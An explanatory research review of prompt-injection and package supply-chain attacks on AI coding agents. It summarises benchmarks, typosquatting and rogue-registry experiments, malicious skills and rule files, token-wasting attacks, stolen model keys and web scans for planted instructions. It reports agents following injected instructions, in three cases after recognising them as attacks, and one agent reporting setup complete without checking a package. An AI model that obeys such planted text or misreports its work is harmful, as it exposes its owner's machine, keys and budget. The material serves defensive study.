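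Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder reports that attacks on it failed in all 129 scenarios in which it controlled a browser. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded at least once in 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5.

An agent that resisted every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to others. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might face, zero successful attacks would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code that Willison discussed. But real attackers look for cases the testers missed rather than choosing at random, and Rehberger later found one in Claude Code.

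Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark. Anthropic replaced both models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In June, it reported that Sonnet 5, one of its cheaper models, resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, although part of the evidence came from a new benchmark and is harder to compare with older results.

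*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 models. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which are the relevant kind for an agent that reads strangers' web pages. It therefore failed about one indirect test in 35, compared with one direct test in 10,000.

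These numbers don't show whether GPT-6 Sol is weaker or stronger than Opus 5, because the two companies' tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts. The Gray Swan competition is still more useful for comparing developers, even though the models it tested are old, because all 13 faced the same rules. Its organizers plan to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and current models.

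The available evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against prompt injection. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, consists of long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model resisted every attack in earlier tests, and harder tests were needed to find its weaknesses. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but it uses fixed rules rather than a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, which leaves less room to overcount successes.

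### Which consequences the tests cover

These experiments mostly count harmful actions, which correspond only loosely to the four consequences. They come closest to measuring arbitrary code execution. In some of the Gray Swan coding scenarios, an attack succeeded when the agent ran a command the attacker chose. In others, it succeeded when the agent changed a file, which may lead to code execution later. The 2.51% rate for coding combines both, so it isn't an estimate of how often an attacker gains control of a machine.

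The experiments also cover information theft, but the published rates do not separate passwords and keys from other data. In AgentDojo, for example, an attacker might obtain a user's calendar, which is private but does not give access to any accounts. PromptArmor scores data theft along with ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems, so its benchmark is closer to what a company would worry about.

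The tests measure only the beginning of downstream damage. An attack counts as a success as soon as a coding agent adds a backdoor, and nobody measures whether a reviewer would have caught it or how many people would have installed the program. An email that misleads a simulated colleague also has no further effects to measure.

These benchmarks almost never measure wasted computation. An attack that kept an agent reading useless pages for hours would normally count as a failed attack, because the agent never took the harmful action the judges were looking for. A model could therefore score very well on all of these benchmarks and still run up a large bill for its owner.

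## Experiments on agents that choose and install packages

A package attack can succeed even when the agent does exactly what its user asked, so experiments on these attacks check which packages the agent installed and where they came from.

### Twelve tampered projects

In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested coding agents on twelve small Python projects, each with working code and one trap. Six projects contained wrong package names, and three directed the agent to an untrusted registry. Another specified a package version with a known vulnerability, one had a build file that changed the package manager's settings, and the last produced an error message recommending the wrong package. One of the registry attacks had two variants, one with the registry on the local machine and the other with it on an outside website.

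The researchers tried nine pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with three Anthropic models, GitHub's Copilot CLI with two of those Anthropic models, Codex with three OpenAI models, and Cursor, which chose its own model. Every agent received the same request to read the project's files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loaded. The request didn't mention security.

Four of the name attacks and the version attack covered ten packages each, with three runs per package, for a total of 30 runs per attack for each pairing. The other attacks used a single project, repeated ten times. Small differences between the ten-run results mean little, since a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%.

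Scoring relied mainly on which packages were present after the run. An agent passed if it avoided the trap or pointed it out before installing anything. An attempt to install one of the misspelled packages, whose names nobody had registered, counted as a failure. Bagmar and Saraf also tested the agents on a few harmless projects, and the agents raised no false alarms.

### Wrong names and wrong sources

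The agents caught ordinary misspellings, such as obvious typos in a README and swapped letters in a project's package list, in 538 of 540 runs. They did worse on names that differed from the real one mainly in a hyphen or dot, and on misspellings that came with a harmless-sounding explanation. Across the four name tests, each with ten packages, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs, and Cursor accounted for 46 of these. In 68 of the 91 cases, the agent noticed the problem only after issuing the command.

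The table shows how many times each pairing caught the harder name attacks and the attacks on sources and settings.

| Harness and model | Changed hyphen or dot (of 30) | Typo with an explanation (of 30) | Dependency confusion (of 10) | Local registry (of 10) | Outside registry (of 10) | Registry hidden in package list (of 10) | Changed settings (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
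| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

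Bagmar and Saraf's conclusion that agents miss wrong sources almost everywhere is fair for the local registry, which the agents caught in 17 of 90 runs, and for the hidden one, which they caught in 25. It is too strong for dependency confusion, which five of the nine pairings caught every time.

The local registry is also a debatable test because programmers often legitimately run a registry on their own machine. Bagmar and Saraf left this attack out of one of their later comparisons because an agent could reasonably trust such a registry. The outside registry is a clearer test. Three pairings refused it in every run, and the other six never refused it.

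When Opus 4.8 refused the local registry in Claude Code, it had first downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It saw that the package searched for keys and tokens and sent off any it found. In a run where Sonnet 4.6 failed, it reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package.

Bagmar and Saraf suspect that the difference between names and sources comes from training data. Security advisories often mention misspelled packages, whereas adding a second registry is normal. They found the option for adding one in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, and one legitimate registry, which distributes builds of the machine-learning library PyTorch, in over 10,000 package lists. They didn't test this explanation, but it would also explain why a changed hyphen is dangerous.

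In 270 runs, no pairing refused to install a version with a known vulnerability. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The other pairings never mentioned it, although the models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly. A warning after installation is more useful here than with malware, because an outdated package does no harm until someone exploits it, so the developer still has time to update.

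Every agent ignored the misleading error message in all ten runs. The agents noticed that the recommended package was not in the project's list of dependencies. They were apparently much more suspicious of instructions in a program's output than of the same kind of instruction in a project file.

### The same model in a different harness

Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all 10 runs with Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf then gave the same model an identical project in Copilot CLI, and it caught the attack in only 9 of 30 runs. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* ≈ 0.0001).

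Neither harness was safer in every test. Sonnet 4.6 missed the outside registry in all ten runs with Claude Code and caught it in all ten with Copilot CLI. With the changed settings, Sonnet caught the attack every time in Claude Code and never in Copilot CLI.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's advantage to a checkpoint before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs it has detected. They think Copilot CLI does better on the outside registry because its built-in instructions warn against untrusted domains. Both explanations are plausible. The experiment shows that the harness matters a great deal, but it can't show which part is responsible, because changing the harness changes many things at once, including the instructions, the tools and the order of steps. The runs also had no person present to approve or reject commands.

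A company that tests a model in one product therefore can't assume the result will hold in another. Anthropic has also released Opus 5.5 since this test, and nobody appears to have repeated the twelve scenarios with it.

### Results for npm and Cargo

Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the attacks with npm and Rust's package manager, Cargo, to see whether the results were specific to Python. They used Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

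On npm, Opus caught a misspelled package, while Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it. All three avoided the misspelled Cargo package, but only Opus recognized it as an attack. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected the spelling because the package didn't exist and the build failed. If an attacker had registered the name, the two models would not have seen this error.

The untrusted-registry attack worked about as well as it did in Python. With npm, Opus refused to use the registry when it was hosted on an outside website. When the registry was local, Opus installed the package with both npm and Cargo and warned the user afterwards. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the packages without warning the user.

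A separate test used 20 vulnerable package versions for each of Python, npm and Cargo. Opus and GPT-5.5 installed all of them. Neither model mentioned any of the vulnerabilities in the Python and Cargo packages. npm automatically prints a security report after an installation, and Opus passed the warning on to the user in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

### From installation to harm

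These tests measure the step just before arbitrary code execution or, in some cases, the execution itself. They provide little evidence about the damage that follows. Bagmar and Saraf used a harmless stand-in for malware that sent the names of the settings in the agent's environment, but not their values, to a server on the same machine. In the registry attack, this code ran when the agent loaded the package to check its work.

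The harm from real malware would depend on factors the experiment held fixed or left out, such as which keys are on the machine, whether the agent runs in a sandbox and how quickly someone notices. A failure in this test could therefore correspond to anything from no loss to the compromise of thousands of other people's machines.

The package manager can also affect when the code runs. In the npm tests, the stand-in ran from an install script. Under npm 12's new default, the same code would not run until a program loaded the package.

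The detection rates also do not measure how often agents encounter such traps. Each test began with a project that someone had already tampered with, and Bagmar and Saraf did not measure how easily an attacker could get such a change into a project people use.

### Invented package names

Even when nobody has tampered with a project, an agent may try to install a package under one of the invented names that slopsquatting exploits. Spracklen and colleagues published the standard early measurement of how often models invent these names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The 5.2% figure is an average, though people often quote it as a minimum. The lowest rate was 3.6%, for GPT-4 Turbo.

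Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they produced against the live registries that November. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, roughly the same as those of the better commercial models two years earlier. Open models showed the clearest improvement, with DeepSeek V3.2 now level with the commercial models at 4.8%.

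Studies can easily overcount invented names. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because the first check counted some correct names as invented. It made this mistake because a Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 179 of 823 names from local coding models as invented, but half of those existed on PyPI. Rates for small models are still high after such corrections. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with only about 1.5 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended.

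An attacker benefits most from names that models invent repeatedly. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real users, found that newer models invented fewer packages than GPT-3.5 and that most of the invented names appeared only once. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't register some of these names, because the registries prohibit them or reserve them for an organization.

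Few people seem to have taken advantage of this so far. Within roughly six months, people had registered 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study. At least one of those packages contained malware, and another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names, which made it possible to compare published names with unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect, although the study could only have detected a large one.

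If the registered names came up as often as the others, only about one recommendation in 2,000 would point to an invented name that someone had since registered. This is a rough average, and a competent attacker would choose the names that models suggest most often. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov tested models that wrote code in a single response, without tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package, by contrast, gets an error and can look for the right one. Bagmar and Saraf ran a control in which a project used a well-known package without naming it in the documentation, and all seven models worked out the correct name every time. However, a single famous package is a very easy test, and the danger is greatest when an attacker has already registered the wrong name, because the agent then gets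 no error.

### Steering an agent's choice

Attackers who can influence which package a model picks do not have to wait for it to make a mistake. Many users download ready-made instructions for their agents. These include rule files, which set standing instructions for a project, and "skills", which combine instructions and code examples for a particular kind of task.

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,070 malicious skills and tested them on eight pairings of harness and model. They hid the harmful part in code examples and configuration templates, which an agent might copy during ordinary work. Bagmar and Saraf report that the attacks succeeded 0% of the time as explicit instructions and 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when the same content was in documentation.

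Qu and colleagues report the 0% rate for explicit instructions in only one pairing, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In that pairing, the documentation attack led the agent to write harmful code in 13.5% of attempts and to run it in 2.3%. The higher range covers all eight pairings and includes code that the agent wrote but never ran. The rates for code that ran were between 2.3% and 27.1%. Documentation did work better than explicit instructions in the one direct comparison, but the gap was much smaller, at 2.3% against zero.

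The harness affected the results here too. The model GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of attempts with Claude Code and 27.1% with OpenHands, which relied on the model's own judgment. In Claude Code, only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models to run its code. That skill added an attacker's registry to the package manager's settings, which is consistent with Bagmar and Saraf's finding that agents pay too little attention to sources.

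Most of these skills did more than influence which package an agent chose. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice directly. The researchers changed rule files so that agents would replace a common Python package with one the attacker controlled. The replacement worked like the original but also printed a harmless message, so the researchers could tell whether code ran the package or only mentioned it.

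Wang and colleagues used rule files tuned on a different agent to get Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to adopt the attacker's package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on which package they replaced. For Cursor, the range was 69% to 98%. These tasks mostly involved writing a single file from scratch. When agents had to change existing projects, the average adoption rate fell to 18.6%, and the package ran in 16.3% of cases. Changing existing projects is closer to everyday programming, but this test included only 43 tasks.

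The attack succeeded in 27 of 87 Claude Code runs. In three of those 27, the agent identified the instruction as an attack and complied anyway. In 33 other runs, the agent tried to use the attacker's package, found that it wasn't installed and went back to the real one. It recognized the attack and refused in 16 runs and used the right package without comment in the remaining 11. So the agent initially followed the malicious file in 60 runs, and more than half of the failed attacks failed for a reason unrelated to security.

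Within the same harness, more capable models were more likely to adopt the attacker's package. Wang and colleagues think this is because these models follow rule files more faithfully. If so, training a model to follow its user's project rules could make this attack easier, unless the model also learns to question the rules.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, reached success rates of up to 100% with malicious skills, but only on fairly small open models, and their tests ended once the model had written the code. In their simpler attacks, models often changed a misspelled package name back to the real one, even when the skill included instructions to use the misspelling. The models were usually more likely to accept a name that looked like a different package.

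### Outdated versions

An agent can choose the right package but declare an outdated version, because the version number comes from its training data. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents on 60 programming tasks covering six package systems. Each task described a feature and left the choice of packages to the agent. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

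GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds, accounts for most of these cases. Both agents chose an outdated version in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs, where they had no package manager command to look up the current one. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated version from npm or PyPI, because they usually let the package manager find the latest release.

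Some of the old versions were sensible choices. For example, one task required compatibility with an old version of Java, and the agents picked a release that supported it. Outdated versions also aren't necessarily vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues want agents to always use the latest release. This brings in security fixes sooner but conflicts with the waiting period that Node.js recommends.

### Agents and human developers

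Bagmar and Saraf did not give their twelve projects to human programmers, so their results can't show that agents are worse than people. Agents may well be better at avoiding obvious misspellings. In a 2016 thesis that Bagmar and Saraf cite, Tschacher recorded 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks. There is no comparable figure for how often people typed the names correctly, but many people clearly installed the wrong package.

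*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people across 117,062 changes to dependencies in public GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available in more than 80% of cases for both groups. However, 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices required a move to a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 13% for people.

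Overall, the agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Singla and colleagues caution that the two groups may have been doing different work. Human contributions averaged almost ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, so people may have been doing more of the routine maintenance in which developers replace old packages in bulk. That could explain much of the difference in fixes, but it is less clear that it would explain why agents chose vulnerable versions more often.

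## Evidence on wasted computation

The experiments on injected instructions and package installation rarely measure how much computation an attack wastes. Other researchers have measured this directly, but mostly for attacks that work through text. For malicious packages, the evidence comes from real incidents in which attackers mined cryptocurrency or used stolen keys to AI models.

### How text runs up a bill

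Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, including the reasoning tokens that many models produce before answering and that users often never see. Injected text can make a model reason longer or an agent take more steps. It can also spoil a long run, so the owner pays for work and then has to discard it.

Extra steps are expensive because the model reads its whole context again at each one. If a run starts with *c* tokens of context and each step adds *d* more, then over *n* steps the model reads

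*n* × *c* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens

An agent that rereads its whole context at each step, starting with 10,000 tokens and adding 1,000 per step, reads 390,000 tokens over 20 steps and 1,180,000 over 40, so doubling the number of steps roughly triples the reading. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that reading still accounts for most of a coding agent's cost.

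### Longer reasoning

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models by adding unrelated puzzles to pages that the models would consult while answering questions. OpenAI's o1 had the largest increases, using 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions and 46 times as many on another. Its answers stayed just as accurate, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

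The added cost per question is small. On the first set, GPT-5's average rose from about 560 reasoning tokens per question to 3,610, which adds about three cents at the price Kumar and colleagues give of $10 per million tokens. The user may not pay even this, because many chatbots are free or charge a flat subscription, which leaves the cost to the company running the service.

Kumar and colleagues also hid puzzles in the README files, code and skills that coding agents use. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of about 4 in Codex, 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, and 10 to 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent. All the resulting programs passed their tests.

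They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, because GPT-5 used more reasoning tokens under attack than o3-mini, and Anthropic's Fable 5 used more than Claude 3.7. But the trend for OpenAI depends on the starting point, since the older o1 used 7,150 tokens on the same questions, about twice as many as GPT-5.

### More steps

An attacker can waste much more computation by prolonging an agent's use of tools. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 464 simple requests that each needed one tool. The attacker used the text that the tool's server sent back to draw the agent into many long calls before supplying the right answer. Average output rose 66- to 658-fold, depending on the model and the set of requests, and the agents still completed most of the tasks. Other people's work on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed. This was a simulation,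 so commercial agents may behave differently.

Users install skills much as they install packages, but a malicious skill can waste computation purely through the instructions the model reads. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote 50 real skills so that agents would do needless checking and reporting. They tested Claude Code and Codex with two models each. The most wasteful version of each skill multiplied token use by 5.4 to 10.1 on average, and by 76 in the worst single case. The agents completed 80% to 92% of the tasks, about the same as with the original skills.

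For each task, Zheng and Chen picked the attempt that used the most computation out of about 20. This exaggerates the effect, since the amount an agent uses varies a good deal by chance. But they also reused ten of the malicious skills, unchanged, on new inputs. The increase was on average 92% as large as before, so chance can't explain much of it.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, used a malicious skill in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. The attacked requests used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as typical requests and, at list prices, cost $0.02 to $1.01 each, compared with $0.01 to $0.19 normally.

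The table gives some of the results behind these ratios.

| Test | Tokens counted | Normal | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, simple tool requests (Zhou and colleagues) | Output | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| o1, factual questions (Kumar and colleagues) | Reasoning | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, sorting notes into categories (Zheng and Chen) | All | 38,410 | 1,013,561 | 26 |
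| OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Dong and colleagues) | Input | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5 |

The largest ratios come from tasks that normally cost almost nothing. The 658-fold increase amounts to about 57,000 tokens, or $1.72 at the $30 per million output tokens that Zheng and Chen give for GPT-5.5. The 26-fold increase added more, raising the cost of one task from $0.21 to $5.41. Across all 50 tasks with GPT-5.5, the total cost rose from $133 to $464, a factor of 3.5. The average ratio for that model was higher, at 6.0, because the cheapest tasks tended to have the largest relative increases.

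### Spoiled runs and spending limits

The most expensive request in the test by Dong and colleagues cost $1.01, more than five times the normal price, and was the only one that failed to return the expected result. The owner would have paid that amount and then had to start again.

None of these studies tested an attack designed to ruin a long run near its end. The direct loss would be the cost of the run so far, the cost of repeating it, and the time spent working out what went wrong. Attacks with other aims can cause the same loss, because an owner may reasonably discard everything an agent did after following a stranger's instruction, even the parts that look fine.

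A spending limit can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. Zheng and Chen stopped each agent once it had written twice as many tokens as its task normally needed. Total token use fell to between 1.2 and 1.4 times the normal level, but the agents completed only 48% to 68% of the tasks. Zheng and Chen could set this limit because they had run each task three times without the attack and knew its normal token use. Someone giving an agent a new task doesn't know this and would have to set a looser limit.

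### Telling an attack from an ordinary bad run

Agents waste a lot of computation even when no one is attacking them. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. In the expensive runs, the agent often opened and edited the same files repeatedly without making progress. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread, about 1.34-fold, when an agent repeats the same task.

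By either measure, a fivefold increase would be unusual for a task whose normal token use is known. But owners seldom run the same task twice, and the agent can't reliably predict how many tokens a task will take. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (at most 0.39).

The extra steps may be easier to notice than the bill. Dong and colleagues note that a user may see an agent repeat the same call in a chat window, but repeated calls in a scheduled task may go unnoticed until someone reads the logs. Even then, needless checking looks a lot like ordinary overcaution. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, two safety models that reviewed the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because nothing in the text was harmful in the usual sense.

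### Endless pages on the real web

The clearest published example of a text attack on computation outside the laboratory is the endless page that Google found while scanning archived web pages. Google groups it with sites that try to keep AI systems away, and suggests that its author may have wanted to waste those systems' resources or make them time out. So whoever wrote it may have been a site owner who dislikes automated visitors rather than a criminal.

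Google does not report that any agent opened the page, or how much computation a visit would have used. A harness that limits how long a page may load, or how much of it reaches the model, would limit the waste to one failed page view. An agent without such limits could keep reading until its context was full or its budget ran out.

### The Ultralytics miner

A malicious package can waste computation by using the machine's processor directly, without making the model do extra work. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a Python package for recognizing objects in images. Bagmar and Saraf give a figure of 8.9 million downloads a month for the package.

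PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of attacks. The attackers first compromised the project's automated build, which then published two infected versions. After the developers released clean versions, the attackers published two more infected ones with an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the infected versions were available for more than 12 hours.

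In the versions that OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) describes, the miner started when a program loaded one of the package's image-recognition models, so a ban on install scripts would not have stopped it. The malicious code was also missing from the project's public repository, so an agent that carefully read the source code there before installing the package would not have found it.

Besides losing processor time, some victims were banned from Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers, for suspected abuse because the miner had run under their accounts. One later version also copied the settings in the machine's environment, which often include keys. Schulz and colleagues could see 196 of the messages it sent back, all from about a minute and a half. Almost half came from GitHub Actions, where builds can install a new release without anyone watching.

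These accounts don't include the number of machines that mined cryptocurrency or the cost to their owners, and they don't mention AI agents among the victims. An agent that set up an image-recognition project while the compromised package was available would have installed the same code as everyone else.

### Stolen model keys

The largest known losses come from stolen keys to AI models. Attackers with such a key can send requests from their own computers at the victim's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking or token jacking.

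Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, describes a gray market that resells access to leading models at a steep discount, often using stolen keys. In cases it investigated, attackers connected stolen credentials to one of these services within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before they were stopped. KPMG reports that a three-person team in Mexico, which normally paid $180 a month, was billed more than $82,000 for 48 hours of use.

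CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an attacker who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. SiliconANGLE adds that this happened in May and that the requests continued until throttling, a limit on the rate of requests, took effect. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) notes that even a victim who can afford the charges may run out of quota and be unable to use its own AI systems.

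These cases show how much a stolen key can cost, but they are weak evidence about malicious packages. In Unit 42's million-dollar cases, the owners had accidentally exposed the credentials, and CrowdStrike's attacker had taken over a cloud account. Unit 42 says that criminals have recently stolen model keys through self-spreading npm packages and warns that these could supply the resale market for years, but it gives no figure for the resulting charges. The typical loss is probably much smaller than in the published cases, because Unit 42 and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks and describe the cases they were called to or chose to publish.

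### When the cost is serious

For a single agent with a spending limit, wasted computation is usually the mildest of the four consequences. The measured text attacks cost the victim between a few cents and a few dollars per task, and the loss ends when someone stops the run. A cryptocurrency miner can use only the machines it reaches, and only while it stays on them.

The cost becomes serious when agents use a malicious skill many times. In Zheng and Chen's tests with GPT-5.5, the malicious skills added an average of $6.60 per task. A company whose agents used such a skill 1,000 times a day would lose $6,600 daily until it noticed. Delays also matter more on shared hardware, where Zhou and colleagues' attack slowed down people who had never used the malicious tool.

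Usage and billing limits may not stop an attacker who has a stolen key. Unit 42 says that many providers don't cap usage by default, and that attackers who take over a privileged account can remove its billing limits and switch off its alerts. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions bills that went past usage caps. Revoking the key stops further charges, but Unit 42 says victims are unlikely to get their money back.

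Attackers also have more reason to steal keys or mine cryptocurrency than to make an agent reason for longer. They can use stolen keys to sell access to a model, and they can keep the cryptocurrency they mine, but running up a stranger's bill earns them nothing unless they want to hurt a competitor, demand a ransom or drive automated visitors away. This may be why real attacks through malicious packages involve large sums, while those through injected text amount to little more than a strange web page.

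Besides adding to the electricity bill, a miner on an agent's machine means that an attacker has been able to run code there. The people behind the Ultralytics attack used the same access to copy keys. Anyone who finds a miner should therefore replace every credential the machine could reach, even if the miner itself did little damage.

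## Scans of the public web and of package registries

Google's researchers found the endless page during a wider search for prompt injections on real websites, which Google published in April 2026. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Other researchers count the malicious packages and skills that attackers upload to registries. Both kinds of scan show what people have published, which the laboratory experiments could not show.

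### Google's search of the web archive

A simple text search for prompt injections mostly finds articles about them, so Google filtered the pages in three steps. Software first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases. The Gemini model then judged whether the suspicious text belonged to the document or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Most of the prompt injections found were fairly harmless. Some were hidden pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone of voice. Others asked AI systems to add useful context when summarizing the page. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in one case with text that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Some site owners tried to keep AI agents away.

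A small number of injections were meant to steal data, but Google's example was a website author's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine, but Google thinks these commands are unlikely to succeed. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects such attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot, which matters because a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion.

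The method can only find injections that use known phrases. It also misses most social media, because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling. Most importantly, an archived page shows that someone attempted an injection, but not whether any agent read or obeyed it.

### How common injections are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the totals that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases and then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

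An agent that read 5,000 random pages a day would meet one of these pages about every 25 days, far less often than in the earlier example, which assumed that one text in a thousand carried a good injection. But agents do not read pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

They also collected about 3,300 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 injections. Some had more than one.

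| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft targeted the AI system's own instructions, and the rest targeted other secrets. Another 157 injections contained commands, some of them destructive, such as one to delete a database. The most common injection was a request for random numbers.

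Site operators had written 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data themselves, while visitors had left only 1.8%, for example in comments. The most worrying case for an agent's owner, an outsider planting instructions on a site the owner trusts, was therefore rare in this archive. Khodayari and colleagues also found copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

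About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. A model would not see these if its harness passed it only the page's text.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarize each page. When the models received plain text, they followed the injection 3.9% of the time, with small models reaching 8%. The rate was 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which can reveal that text is hidden. However, some models failed to produce a usable answer from these longer inputs. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 attempts across all formats. The test covered only summaries, so a successful injection could only distort an answer.

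### Disagreement about severity

Security companies describe the same kind of material in much more alarming terms. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized". Its figures come from data Palo Alto Networks collects while protecting customers. Attempts to produce irrelevant output were the largest group, at 28.6%, followed by attempts to destroy data, at 14.2%. Unit 42 does not say how many cases these percentages are based on.

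Unit 42's main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in many ways and meant to persuade an AI system to approve the advertisement. The page took far more effort to make than the malicious examples Google describes. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking system.

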